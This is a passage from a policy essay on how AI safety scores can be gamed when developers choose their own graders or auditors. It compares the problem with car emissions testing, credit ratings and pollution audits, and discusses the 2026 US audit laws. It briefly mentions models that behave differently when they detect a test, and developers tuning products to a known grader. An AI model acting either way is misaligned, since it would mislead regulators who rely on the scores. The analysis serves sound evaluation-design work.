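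The choice of authority still mattered after approval, because only the authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw the certificate. Germany's authority accused Fiat Chrysler of using a defeat device in certain models. Italy's authority, which had approved those cars, disagreed, and the dispute went to mediation.

The inquiry found that the system made leniency profitable, but it found little direct evidence that carmakers had obtained lenient treatment. The Commission had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest, and the authorities and technical services denied that the fees affected their independence. However, one company acknowledged that a technical service might risk losing carmakers' business if it ran extra tests on its own initiative.

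Better evidence comes from New York State, which licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, to inspect cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of an inspection, so stations can compete by passing cars but not by charging less. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. When a driver didn't return, the station lost their repair work as well as the inspection fee.

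In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million inspections at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage, as well as the year and neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival cut failures by a little over 1%.

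That is a small effect, and busy streets differ from quiet ones in many ways. The comparisons within the data are what make the explanation convincing:

| Inspections | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
|---|---|
| All cars | Up 0.09 points |
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | Up 0.25 points |
| Cars from model year 2001 onwards | No change |
| Cars at stations less than a year old | Up 0.29 points |
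| Luxury cars | No significant change |
| Vehicles at stations that serve only their owner's fleet | No increase |

Fleet stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of nearby stations. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch stations, so a station gains less by pleasing them. New stations need customers most, and they responded most strongly to nearby competition.

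The most useful result for anyone designing a rule is the difference between older and newer cars, which shows that it matters less who chooses the tester when the test leaves the tester little discretion. The inspector plugs into the car's computer, which stores fault codes and runs its own checks. A dishonest mechanic can erase the codes and inspect the car before the computer finds the fault again. Erasing the codes also resets the checks, so the rules limit how many can be incomplete. Cars up to model year 2000 could have two incomplete checks, and later cars only one. That slightly stricter limit made the trick much harder, and competition had no measurable effect among the later cars.

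Audits had not removed the effect of competition, even though New York State carried out nearly 7,000 of them in 2010 alone, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109. The stations had to break the law to please a customer, whereas an AI evaluator can usually please one legally by adopting a generous rubric. Competition could well have a larger effect on AI evaluation as a result.

### What Europe changed

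The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which has applied since September 2020, still lets carmakers choose which national authority approves their cars. But the Commission can now review how those authorities work, test cars itself, withdraw approvals and impose penalties, even when the authority that approved a car won't act. Member states must test cars already on the road, and qualified outsiders may test them too.

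In its statement *A step in the right direction*, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament welcomed the new checks but called them an insufficient response to a scandal of this scale.

There is still little evidence of how well the reform has worked. In 2019, the European Court of Auditors expected the checks on cars in use to depend on how each country organised them, and thought that few outsiders would be able to afford the tests. The figures on fuel use and nitrogen oxides don't show whether the reform worked, because the improvements followed the new test procedures and began before the regulation applied. *Article 90* (2020) of the regulation gave the Commission until 1 September 2026 to evaluate the regulation, using reports from member states. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued nine months before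 that deadline, would amend the regulation and simplify car testing.

Each of these remedies did little for the problems it wasn't designed to solve:

| Problem | Main remedy | What the remedy left open |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers tuned cars to a fixed test | A more realistic laboratory test, and fuel meters in new cars | New loopholes, above all for plug-in hybrids |
| Volkswagen's software recognised the test | Tests on the road with portable instruments | Tuning to the permitted road conditions |
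| Carmakers chose who tested them | EU supervision of national authorities, and fresh tests of cars in use | Carmakers' freedom to choose an authority |

The American experience confirms that the problems are separate. Volkswagen couldn't shop among national authorities in the United States, because the EPA was the only one. The EPA also didn't depend on payments from carmakers, and it tested cars in use. It still approved Volkswagen's diesels from the 2009 model year onwards, because a laboratory test can't expose software that detects laboratory tests.

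### A road test for AI

In the AI equivalent of a road test, the regulator would take a random sample of a released model's conversations with real users, grade it with the official test's grader, and compare the rate of harmful responses with the rate in the official test. A much higher rate in ordinary use could mean that the test questions were unrepresentative, that the developer had trained the model to suit the test, or that the model behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested. OpenAI used a check of this kind to estimate political bias in ordinary ChatGPT use, but it chose both the sample and the grader itself.

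Europe's fuel meters are a precedent for collecting such data on a large scale. Garages and inspectors read the meters during repairs and inspections, with the owner's consent. Conversations are far more private than fuel use, so a regulator might have the developer remove identifying details, or run the grader on the developer's computers and receive only the verdicts.

A regulator could also open ordinary accounts and mix test questions with everyday requests, much as the EPA borrows cars from private owners. The engineers in West Virginia didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, because anyone can get hold of a car. AI researchers may need more legal protection than those engineers did, since some software contracts forbid customers to test the product.

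None of these checks would catch evaluator shopping by itself. Suppose that 12% of a model's answers are harmful, both in the official test and in ordinary use, and that the developer has chosen a grader that misses a quarter of the harmful ones. The grader would report 9% in both settings. Comparing the two figures wouldn't reveal the error, just as comparing laboratory and road emissions wouldn't reveal a fault in an instrument used for both. To find the error, the regulator would have to apply a second grader that the developer didn't choose to the same answers.

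Engineers can settle a dispute over a car's emissions reading by measuring with a second instrument. Laboratories calibrate their equipment with gas of a known concentration, so two sound instruments give nearly the same reading. If the readings differ, engineers can find out which instrument is faulty. Volkswagen could dispute the conditions of a road test, but it couldn't claim that a gram of nitrogen oxides was a different amount outside the laboratory.

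A developer can make that kind of claim about harm and may be right. The nearest thing to a calibration gas is a set of reference labels, but people disagree about those too, as the two clinicians in Afrasyab's study did. Car regulators have also argued about what counts as normal driving and how often people charge a hybrid, but those arguments are about how to run the car during the test. Once regulators settle them, they can read the result from the instrument, whereas an AI regulator also has to decide what its instrument should count as harm.

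## Standard graders for AI rules

A regulator could choose the grader itself and require every developer to use it with the same settings, so that none of them could look for a more lenient one. The regulator would then have to find a good grader and keep it working for as long as the rule lasts.

### What two laboratories have to share

Two laboratories that test the same model under one standard should get nearly the same score. Naming the grader in the standard isn't enough to ensure this. For instance, the "AILuminate Judge" on Jeon and colleagues' panel of seven graders was Claude Sonnet 4.5 following a set of instructions. The official grader for AILuminate, a public benchmark for AI safety, is a confidential combination of several models. The two graders could easily give different scores despite sharing a name.

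A language model can also apply the same rubric in different ways. RAND compared five methods, including one that uses a single rubric and one that splits it into separate criteria.

The answers have to be comparable too. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that answer length could change an attack's measured success by up to 30% when a keyword detector did the grading. Earlier researchers had used different lengths, so nobody could compare their results. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.

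The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), warns that companies hosting the same model may run it in different forms, some compressed to save computing power. It also warns that a model's answers vary slightly even at temperature zero because of how the host batches requests. An LLM judge is also a hosted model, so its verdicts can vary for the same reasons.

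A usable standard would therefore have to specify:

- the length of the answers, and the version and host of the model that produced them;
- the exact version of the grader, its full instructions, and how much of the conversation it reads;
- the mark at which an answer counts as harmful, and what happens when a verdict is missing;
- a set of stored answers with known verdicts, and how closely a laboratory's copy of the grader must reproduce them.

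The stored answers show that a laboratory has set up the grader properly, but not that the grader's verdicts are right. A keyword detector, for example, makes the same mistakes in every laboratory.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a single mandated grader. The regulator publishes the grading model, the rubric and the settings, so anyone with the answers being graded can check the score. This design works only if the grader is good.

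Alternatively, the rule can name a panel and say how to combine its verdicts. The method of combining them can matter as much as the choice of judges. In the deception test by Fogliato and colleagues, GPT-5.5 flagged 22 of 120 conversations and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 24, with 10 in common. Suppose a rule makes these two judges the panel and requires at least 80% of conversations to be clean:

| Rule for combining verdicts | Conversations that count as violations | Clean | Result |
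|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two judges' rates | 23 | 81% | Pass |
| The stricter judge's rate | 24 | 80% | Pass |
| The strictest verdict on each conversation | 36 | 70% | Fail |
| Only conversations that both judges flag | 10 | 92% | Pass |

The model passes when the two judges' scores are averaged but fails when the stricter verdict on each conversation counts, even though it would pass under either judge alone. This happens because the judges mostly objected to different conversations, and the strictest-verdict rule fails every conversation that either judge objected to. A law that made "the strictest verdict" decisive without defining it would be ambiguous. The model would pass at 80% if the phrase meant the stricter judge's overall score, but fail at 70% if it meant the stricter verdict on each conversation.

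The gap between a strictest-verdict rule and a majority rule can widen as a panel grows. In about 45% of the cases that Jeon and colleagues graded, between one and four of the seven judges called the answer harmful. A strictest-verdict rule would count all of those answers as harmful. Their majority rule counts only those with four votes, or fewer if some judges fail to return a verdict. For example, three votes are enough when only five judges respond. A strictest-verdict rule makes most sense for something like weapons instructions, where missing a violation does far more harm than a false alarm.

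A regulator that doesn't want to pick winners could keep an approved list, which any grader can join by matching reference labels closely enough. Developers could still choose the most lenient grader on the list, but the entry requirement limits how much they gain. If every approved grader catches at least a share $Se_{\min}$ of harmful answers, then on average a model can meet a limit $t$ only if its true rate is

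$$\pi \le \frac{t}{Se_{\min}}.$$

With a 10% limit, the worst model that could pass has a true rate of 11.1% if the minimum is 90%, or 14.3% if the minimum is 70%. These bounds hold only if the grader does as well on the new model's answers as it did in the qualifying test, and Fiedler's results give some reason to doubt that it will.

Finally, the regulator can keep the grader secret, or draw one at random from a pool after the developer has submitted its model. Either way, the developer doesn't know the grader in advance, so it can't shop for one. But a random draw makes the result depend partly on luck. Developers would want to resubmit after an unlucky draw, so the regulator would have to limit attempts.

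Secrecy is now easier to arrange. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" test on secure cloud computers, in which Google can't see the outside evaluator's questions and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. The same arrangement could presumably hide a grader. A developer that fails would still want to know why, so the regulator would need to show it the answers that failed or let an independent reviewer read them.

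### How a grader would qualify

The quality of an approved list of graders depends on the test for getting onto it. HarmBench suggests a first test using three kinds of answer that are hard to grade: ones where the model refuses but then complies, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Many graders that researchers had been using handled these badly.

The main test would need a large set of reference labels. Yang and colleagues show one way to produce them, having used three language models to grade 37,660 answers to risky questions in Chinese. When all three models agreed, the researchers kept the verdict, and experts checked 20% of those cases. When only two agreed, a fourth model decided and experts checked 40%. When all three differed, experts checked 80%. An expert's verdict always replaced the models' verdict.

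This has people spend their time on the cases where the models are least certain, but it causes a problem when qualifying graders. A mistake that all the models make will usually end up in the reference labels, and a candidate grader that makes the same mistake would be marked correct. A regulator would want people to check more of the unanimous cases than Yang and colleagues did, particularly if a candidate comes from the same company as one of the labelling models.

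Researchers compared seven safety judges with these labels and found that none was best on every measure. All seven caught fewer harmful answers when the attack hid the message in the first letters of successive pieces of text. A single accuracy figure would hide this weakness, so the entry test should set minimum standards for each type of harm and attack, covering both false alarms and misses. The labels would also have to stay secret, or vendors could train graders to reproduce them.

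### The nearest existing models

HarmBench is close to a single mandated grader. Its creators counted at least nine incompatible ways of testing attacks in earlier research and wanted to replace them with one. They published 510 harmful requests and two graders. One, for copyright requests, checks whether an answer contains protected text. The other is a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to recognise whether an answer attempts the harmful task. They chose a model anyone can download because commercial graders "can change under the hood without warning" or disappear within a year.

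HarmBench has no legal force, and researchers are free to use only part of it. Zhang used its requests with a different grader, so a HarmBench score may not come from HarmBench's grader.

AILuminate is closer to the hidden design. MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, runs it. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official test of 12,000 undisclosed questions, with 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard. Developers can practise on a separate set of the same size. MLCommons also keeps reserve questions that it can rotate in to see whether models have merely adapted to the old ones.

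The grader is a group of models, some of which MLCommons trained on verdicts from human raters. MLCommons doesn't disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts. Each system gets a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent", based mostly on how its rate of violations compares with that of a reference system. A system is "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Poor" if it is three times the reference rate or more.

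Even when all developers use the same grader, the grade measures only part of a model's safety. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. MLCommons's separate jailbreak benchmark is still a draft.

AILuminate is voluntary too, though MLCommons can punish cheating by restricting the use of its trademarks or banning a system permanently. AILuminate may also gain influence through purchasing. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that would turn scores into a risk label for buyers, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm.

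Government bodies have so far standardised testing procedures more than graders. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated testing in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. In August, NIST (2026) announced another framework, which is meant to be "extensible, adaptable, and customizable", nearly the opposite of a fixed grader.

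A third NIST project does use the same metrics for every model, testing volunteers' models on hidden data, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST plans to add language tasks, but NIST hasn't announced a grader for harmful answers.

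The international guidance sets firmer principles, under which evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders when they compare models, and should check automatic graders against human verdicts. But it doesn't name a grader, and it excludes the tests that produce harmful-response rates, which are tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

| Existing model | How far it fixes the grader | Legal force |
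|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Fully, with a published grader and a fixed answer length | None |
| AILuminate | Fully in official tests, with a confidential grader | None, but MLCommons can ban cheats |
| NIST's draft guidance | Good practice only | None |
| NIST's testing service | Common scoring, so far for image tasks | None |
| International network's guidance | Same grader for every model in a comparison, but none named | None |
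| ISO's planned testing specification | Not settled | None unless a law or contract adopts it |
| European accuracy standard | Probably procedure only | A recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, but not the only one |

Two of these are still in preparation. Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, reports that Singapore proposed the international specification for testing generative AI. ISO, which would publish it, lists it at an early stage of development. The European standards bodies' work matters more legally, because a provider that follows an officially listed standard can presume it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but a provider can meet that requirement with a grader it chooses itself.

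### Training against a known grader

A developer that knows the official grader can build it into its product. Suppose that 120 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful and that the grader catches 70% of harmful answers. The developer runs the grader on every answer before the user sees it and replaces whatever it flags with a refusal. The filter removes 84 harmful answers and misses 36. The official test uses the same grader, so it misses the same 36 and counts zero harmful answers.

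The product is safer, since its harmful-response rate has fallen from 12% to 3.6%. So training against a grader isn't pure cheating, and with a perfect grader it would be what the regulator wants. But the product now gets the same score as one that never gives a harmful answer, so the score no longer gives the developer any reason to fix the remaining 36 harmful answers. European carmakers created a similar gap between official and real figures by tuning their cars to a fixed driving cycle.

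Ghosh and colleagues give this danger as their reason for keeping the grader secret. MLCommons also forbids developers to tune a model to refuse whole topics from the hazard list, and requires an advertised product to have the same safety features as the tested one. Mazeika and colleagues recommend scoring models with a grader that developers didn't use in training, which is a less secretive defence. A regulator could publish one grader and hold back another, then investigate any model that does much better on the published one. It could also have people read a sample of answers the official grader cleared. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain about seven harmful answers.

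### Mistakes that everyone shares

A bad standard grader distorts every developer's score, whereas one bad grader distorts only a few scores when developers choose their own graders. If the standard grader misses a certain kind of harmful answer, every developer can ignore that kind of harm and still pass.

The usual reply is that comparisons are still fair if every system is graded with the same mistakes. AILuminate relies on this argument. Its grader tends to raise false alarms because MLCommons designed it to miss as few harmful answers as possible. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference system's score to contain the same bias, which should remove much of its effect on the grades.

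That works for misses, which largely cancel out of a comparison, as they do between the two groups in a cancer trial. But false alarms don't cancel out, because they add almost the same amount to both scores and so shrink the ratio between them. Suppose the reference system gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another system does so 3% of the time, which should earn a "Poor". A grader that catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 3% of acceptable ones reports 4.0% and 5.9%. The ratio falls just below 1.5, so the second system gets a "Good".

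A better reply is that a shared mistake is easier to find and fix. Hundreds of people would examine a single official grader, and correcting it once would correct every later score. Outsiders may never learn of a mistake in a private rubric. This argument is much stronger if the official grader is published rather than secret.

### Whose definition of harm the judge applies

A legislature that mandates an LLM judge will want it to apply the law's definition of harm. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do this by giving 13 of them an ordinary safety policy and then two altered ones. The first altered policy declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The second declared any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, so even asking where to find help with self-harm would be a violation.

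On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts but should have changed more than 15%. Their accuracy against the policy they were given fell by up to 15 percentage points. Removing the ordinary policy made almost no difference, which suggests that the judges had been relying on what they learned in training.

Two further tests support that explanation. When Alloula and colleagues told the judges that only ball sports were unsafe, most classified the sports examples perfectly, so they could follow an unfamiliar rule. But Anthropic's Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of cases wrong when the text was harmful in the ordinary sense and had nothing to do with sport. In the other test, the researchers kept the altered policies but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". The judges then made more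 than twice as many of the required changes, but still not all of them.

The main experiments graded users' requests, not models' answers, but the paper reports a consistent pattern for both. The altered policies were also stranger than most laws would be. If a law defines harm roughly as the big AI companies do, the judge would probably apply it as intended. But if a country departs from that definition, for example by restricting advice about alcohol, the judge may apply the companies' policy while supposedly grading against the law, and the score would not show this.

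Neutral labels are an easy partial remedy. A regulator could also build its qualifying test around cases where the law and ordinary safety policies conflict, since a judge that doesn't apply the law will get those cases wrong. Or it could train a classifier on reference labels that follow the law, as MLCommons trained parts of its grader on its own standard. Such a classifier might be hard to adapt if the law changed. Two of the three specialised safety judges in the study did poorly on the ball-sports test.

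### Replacing the grader

A formal standard can easily take more than two years to write, and a grader can become outdated in that time. HarmBench's creators found in 2024 that its classifier beat every existing alternative. Two years later, Schwinn and colleagues found that the classifier performed close to chance on difficult answers from newer attacks.

Some updates don't require a new grader. Alloula and colleagues tested judges on 194 requests that used slang or referred to events from after mid-2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, by about 10%. A standards body could issue a monthly glossary of such terms. For larger changes, the law could name the body that maintains the grader, so that an upgrade wouldn't need a parliamentary vote.

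The model underlying a standard grader will eventually need replacing, and the old and new scores will not be directly comparable. Suppose the old grader catches 70% of harmful answers, the new one catches 90%, and both wrongly flag 1% of acceptable answers. With the old grader, a 5% limit on flagged answers admitted models whose true rate of harmful answers was as high as 5.8%. If the regulator keeps that limit, the new grader will admit only models with a true rate of 4.5% or less, and some that passed last year will fail without having changed. To admit the same models as before, the regulator would have to raise the limit to 6.2%, which would look like weakening the rule. Either choice is defensible, but the regulator should make it openly, using reference labels to measure both graders.

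AILuminate handles change differently. Developers must describe results from a retired version of the benchmark as "obsolete", and the reference system improves as the best small open models do. A system that gives harmful answers 2% of the time would be rated "Good" if the reference system's rate were also 2%, but only "Fair" once the reference rate fell to 1%. That suits a benchmark meant to encourage progress, but if a law used the same standard, improvements in other companies' models could make a product illegal.

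### Who would own it

Someone has to pay for a standard grader, keep its details confidential and decide when to change it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare possible developers of AI tests, and the same considerations apply to graders. A government institute is independent and can use classified information, but it needs a large budget. AI companies have the expertise but also a conflict of interest. Outside organisations can have one too if they depend on those companies for work. The researchers favour a larger role for government where a failure would do serious damage and private incentives conflict with the public interest.

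MLCommons shows how hard it is to keep a standard grader independent of the regulated companies. Large companies share its board with academics and small firms, and employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped write the AILuminate paper. Companies that sponsored the benchmark could have their systems included in the first results. This doesn't show that the grades are biased, and AILuminate would probably be worse without those employees' work. But if a law adopted AILuminate, MLCommons would have to keep the grader secret from companies whose staff help run the project.

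The model inside the grader also has an owner. All seven judges on Jeon and colleagues' panel run on models from just three companies: Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. HarmBench's classifier is built on a Meta model. If the official judge were a commercial service, rivals might have to send its owner answers from their unreleased products.

Given that judges tend to favour their own family, a rule might bar each company's judge from grading that company's products. The deception scores from Fogliato and colleagues show what this would do to a panel of three, with 85% as the pass mark:

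| System under test | Average of all three judges | Average without the system's own judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.7%, pass | 87.5%, pass |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7%, pass | 81.5%, fail |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.3%, fail | 58.5%, fail |

Barring a company's own judge turns Claude Opus 4.7's pass into a fail, but the new result isn't obviously fairer, because each system is now graded by a different panel. GPT-5.5 is no longer graded by the harshest judge, which is its own, while Grok 4.3 is no longer graded by the most lenient. A regulator could instead keep one panel for every system and use reference labels to measure how often it errs on each company's answers. If the panel missed 10% of one company's violations and 30% of another's, it would be unfair to the first company, whoever had built the judges.

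## Scoring by an outside body

A law can take grading away from developers by having an independent body test the model and grade its answers. The law doesn't need to name a grader. In 2026, Illinois required yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers, California and Connecticut passed laws on approving private evaluators, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors.

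A developer that can choose the outside body can still shop for a favorable result. Suppose a state approves five evaluators whose errors resemble those of the five graders in the invented case. Even if all five were honest, a developer that could get a private reading from each before choosing one would get its unsafe model passed 84% of the time, compared with 31% if the state picked the evaluator at random.

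### Four questions about an outside scorer

An auditor's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who chooses its method and who checks its work. A law can specify one of these without specifying the others.

A developer that selects its own scorer can look for a lenient one without bribing anyone. It can read what each auditor has published, ask other companies about their experience and hold a few introductory meetings.

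Being paid by the developer gives an auditor a separate reason to pass models, even when the law forbids tying the fee to the result. Suppose an audit costs $1 million a year, and a developer rehires its auditor with a probability of 90% after a pass and 60% after a fail. If later models all pass, a developer that rehires the auditor will buy an average of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ more audits. Passing the current model therefore brings the auditor an average of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ future audits, and failing it brings $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. An honest fail costs the auditor an average of $3 million in future fees, three times its fee for one audit.

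If the law fixes the method in detail, it matters less who applies it. In New York's car inspections, competition between stations had no measurable effect on newer cars, for which the rules left inspectors less discretion. If auditors choose their own methods, they will differ more, so a developer has more to gain by shopping among them. If auditors only apply the developer's method, using an outside auditor does not make a lenient rubric stricter.

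Checking an auditor's scores means having someone else grade some of the same answers. Without that, a regulator that sees one auditor pass more models than another can't tell whether the first is more lenient or has safer clients.

### What credit ratings show

Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. A rating is an assessment of how likely the company is to repay, and many financial rules depend on it, such as limits on how many low-rated bonds an insurer may hold.

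The rating agency Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. They rose only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer. A general change of outlook at S&P would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

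Competition didn't correct the problem. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the period when a third agency, Fitch, was taking market share from the two established ones. The established agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined how a leading rating agency used its discretion on 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds that a bank divides into safer and riskier slices. The agency used a statistical model to calculate how large the top-rated slice could be, but the agency often allowed a larger one. The adjustments were biggest where the model allowed the smallest top-rated slices, and the bundles with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.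 An AI auditor allowed to override its own grader would have the same kind of discretion.

None of these studies observed an issuer collecting several opinions and discarding the bad ones. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) came closer in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, finding that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had published only the most favourable opinion. They call this evidence suggestive.

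For ordinary corporate bonds, however, *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) found no support for the idea that shopping explained why some companies paid for a third rating. The third rating mattered mainly when S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade or junk. This roughly fits Skreta and Veldkamp's model, which predicts less shopping for simple assets because agencies' ratings of them differ less.

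Their study also shows how a rule for combining ratings can encourage companies to buy another rating. Under common regulations, the lower rating counts when a bond has two, and the middle one counts when it has three. A third rating can therefore improve a bond's official status but never worsen it. An AI rule that combined auditors' scores in this way would give every developer whose first two auditors disagreed a reason to pay for a third audit.

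A rating agency with different customers may improve its competitors' ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, which charges investors, began rating the same companies. Issuers still paid S&P, but investors could now compare its ratings with those from Egan-Jones.

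### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on reforming auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 473 plants to either the new system or the old one.

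For the other group, the researchers changed several things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant had no control over the money.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of each auditor's readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

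Auditors reported that 7% of the plants under the old system exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the technicians' back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully at plants in the new system. Their skill and equipment were the same in both groups, so the difference came from their incentives.

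Pollution also fell at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, with most of the reduction at the plants that had been polluting most. This is the experiment's most important result for AI policy, because a more accurate score is useful mainly if it leads companies to make their products safer.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Random assignment of auditors might have produced most of the improvement, or repeat readings by technicians might have made auditors behave just as well even if plants had still chosen them. The accuracy bonus was added a year after the other changes, but comparing the two years gives weaker evidence than a separate random trial would have. A legislature that copied only the central fund could not count on the 80% improvement.

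Two sound readings of the same chimney should be similar, so a large gap between an auditor's reading and the back-check was good evidence of a false report. AI regulators lack this advantage. Before they could penalise auditors for disagreeing with a back-check, they would need to give them a shared rubric and reference labels.

### What the laws of 2026 require

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers roughly the same companies as the laws in California and New York. From 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee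 can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which mostly means publishing a safety framework and following it. Suppose the framework requires that the company's own judge flag no more than 5% of answers. The auditor would check whether the company ran that judge and met the limit, but wouldn't have to check whether another judge would have flagged 20%.

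An ambitious auditor could interpret the scope of its audit more broadly. The developer's duties that it checks include a ban, like California's, on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover hiding unfavourable scores. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which could include rules on who may change a grader and when. But a developer that dislikes this broad interpretation can hire a different auditor the following year.

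The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that expects a bad report therefore has a reason to end the contract before the auditor delivers one, much as European carmakers withdrew applications they expected to fail. American securities rules require a listed company to announce when it dismisses its auditor and to disclose any recent disagreements between them. The audit section of the Illinois act has no similar rule.

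California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither requires companies to be audited. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, notes that legislators had previously considered a version of SB 53 that would have required a yearly audit.

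SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a state approves to assess AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that legislators dropped two parts of the bill. Under the original version, if a person sued over an injury, the court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption first, and later removed a plan for a state commission that would have set safety standards.

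The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. An IVO may accept payment from the companies it assesses if the payment is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result. Unlike an Illinois auditor, an IVO can assess the risks of the model itself, so it could score the model with a grader of its choice. A court may consider an audit as evidence but needn't treat it as decisive.

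The agency can suspend an IVO for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor record-keeping, but the law doesn't require anyone to regrade a sample of answers. Each IVO must summarise its methods in a yearly report to the agency and the legislature. If those summaries are public, they will help outsiders judge the IVOs but also help developers find the most lenient one.

The other bill, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, sets up a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell a "covered" audit in California. They can't audit systems they helped build, and they must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. An earlier version barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while working on the audit. The law covers audits of a company's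 internal controls, so a firm that only graded a model's answers might not need to register.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by both AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), summarises the other efforts. Connecticut's law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. The essay also says that SB 813 failed, but only the version that offered legal protection did.

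The White House has relied on promises. In September, six companies signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

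| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Developer | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework |
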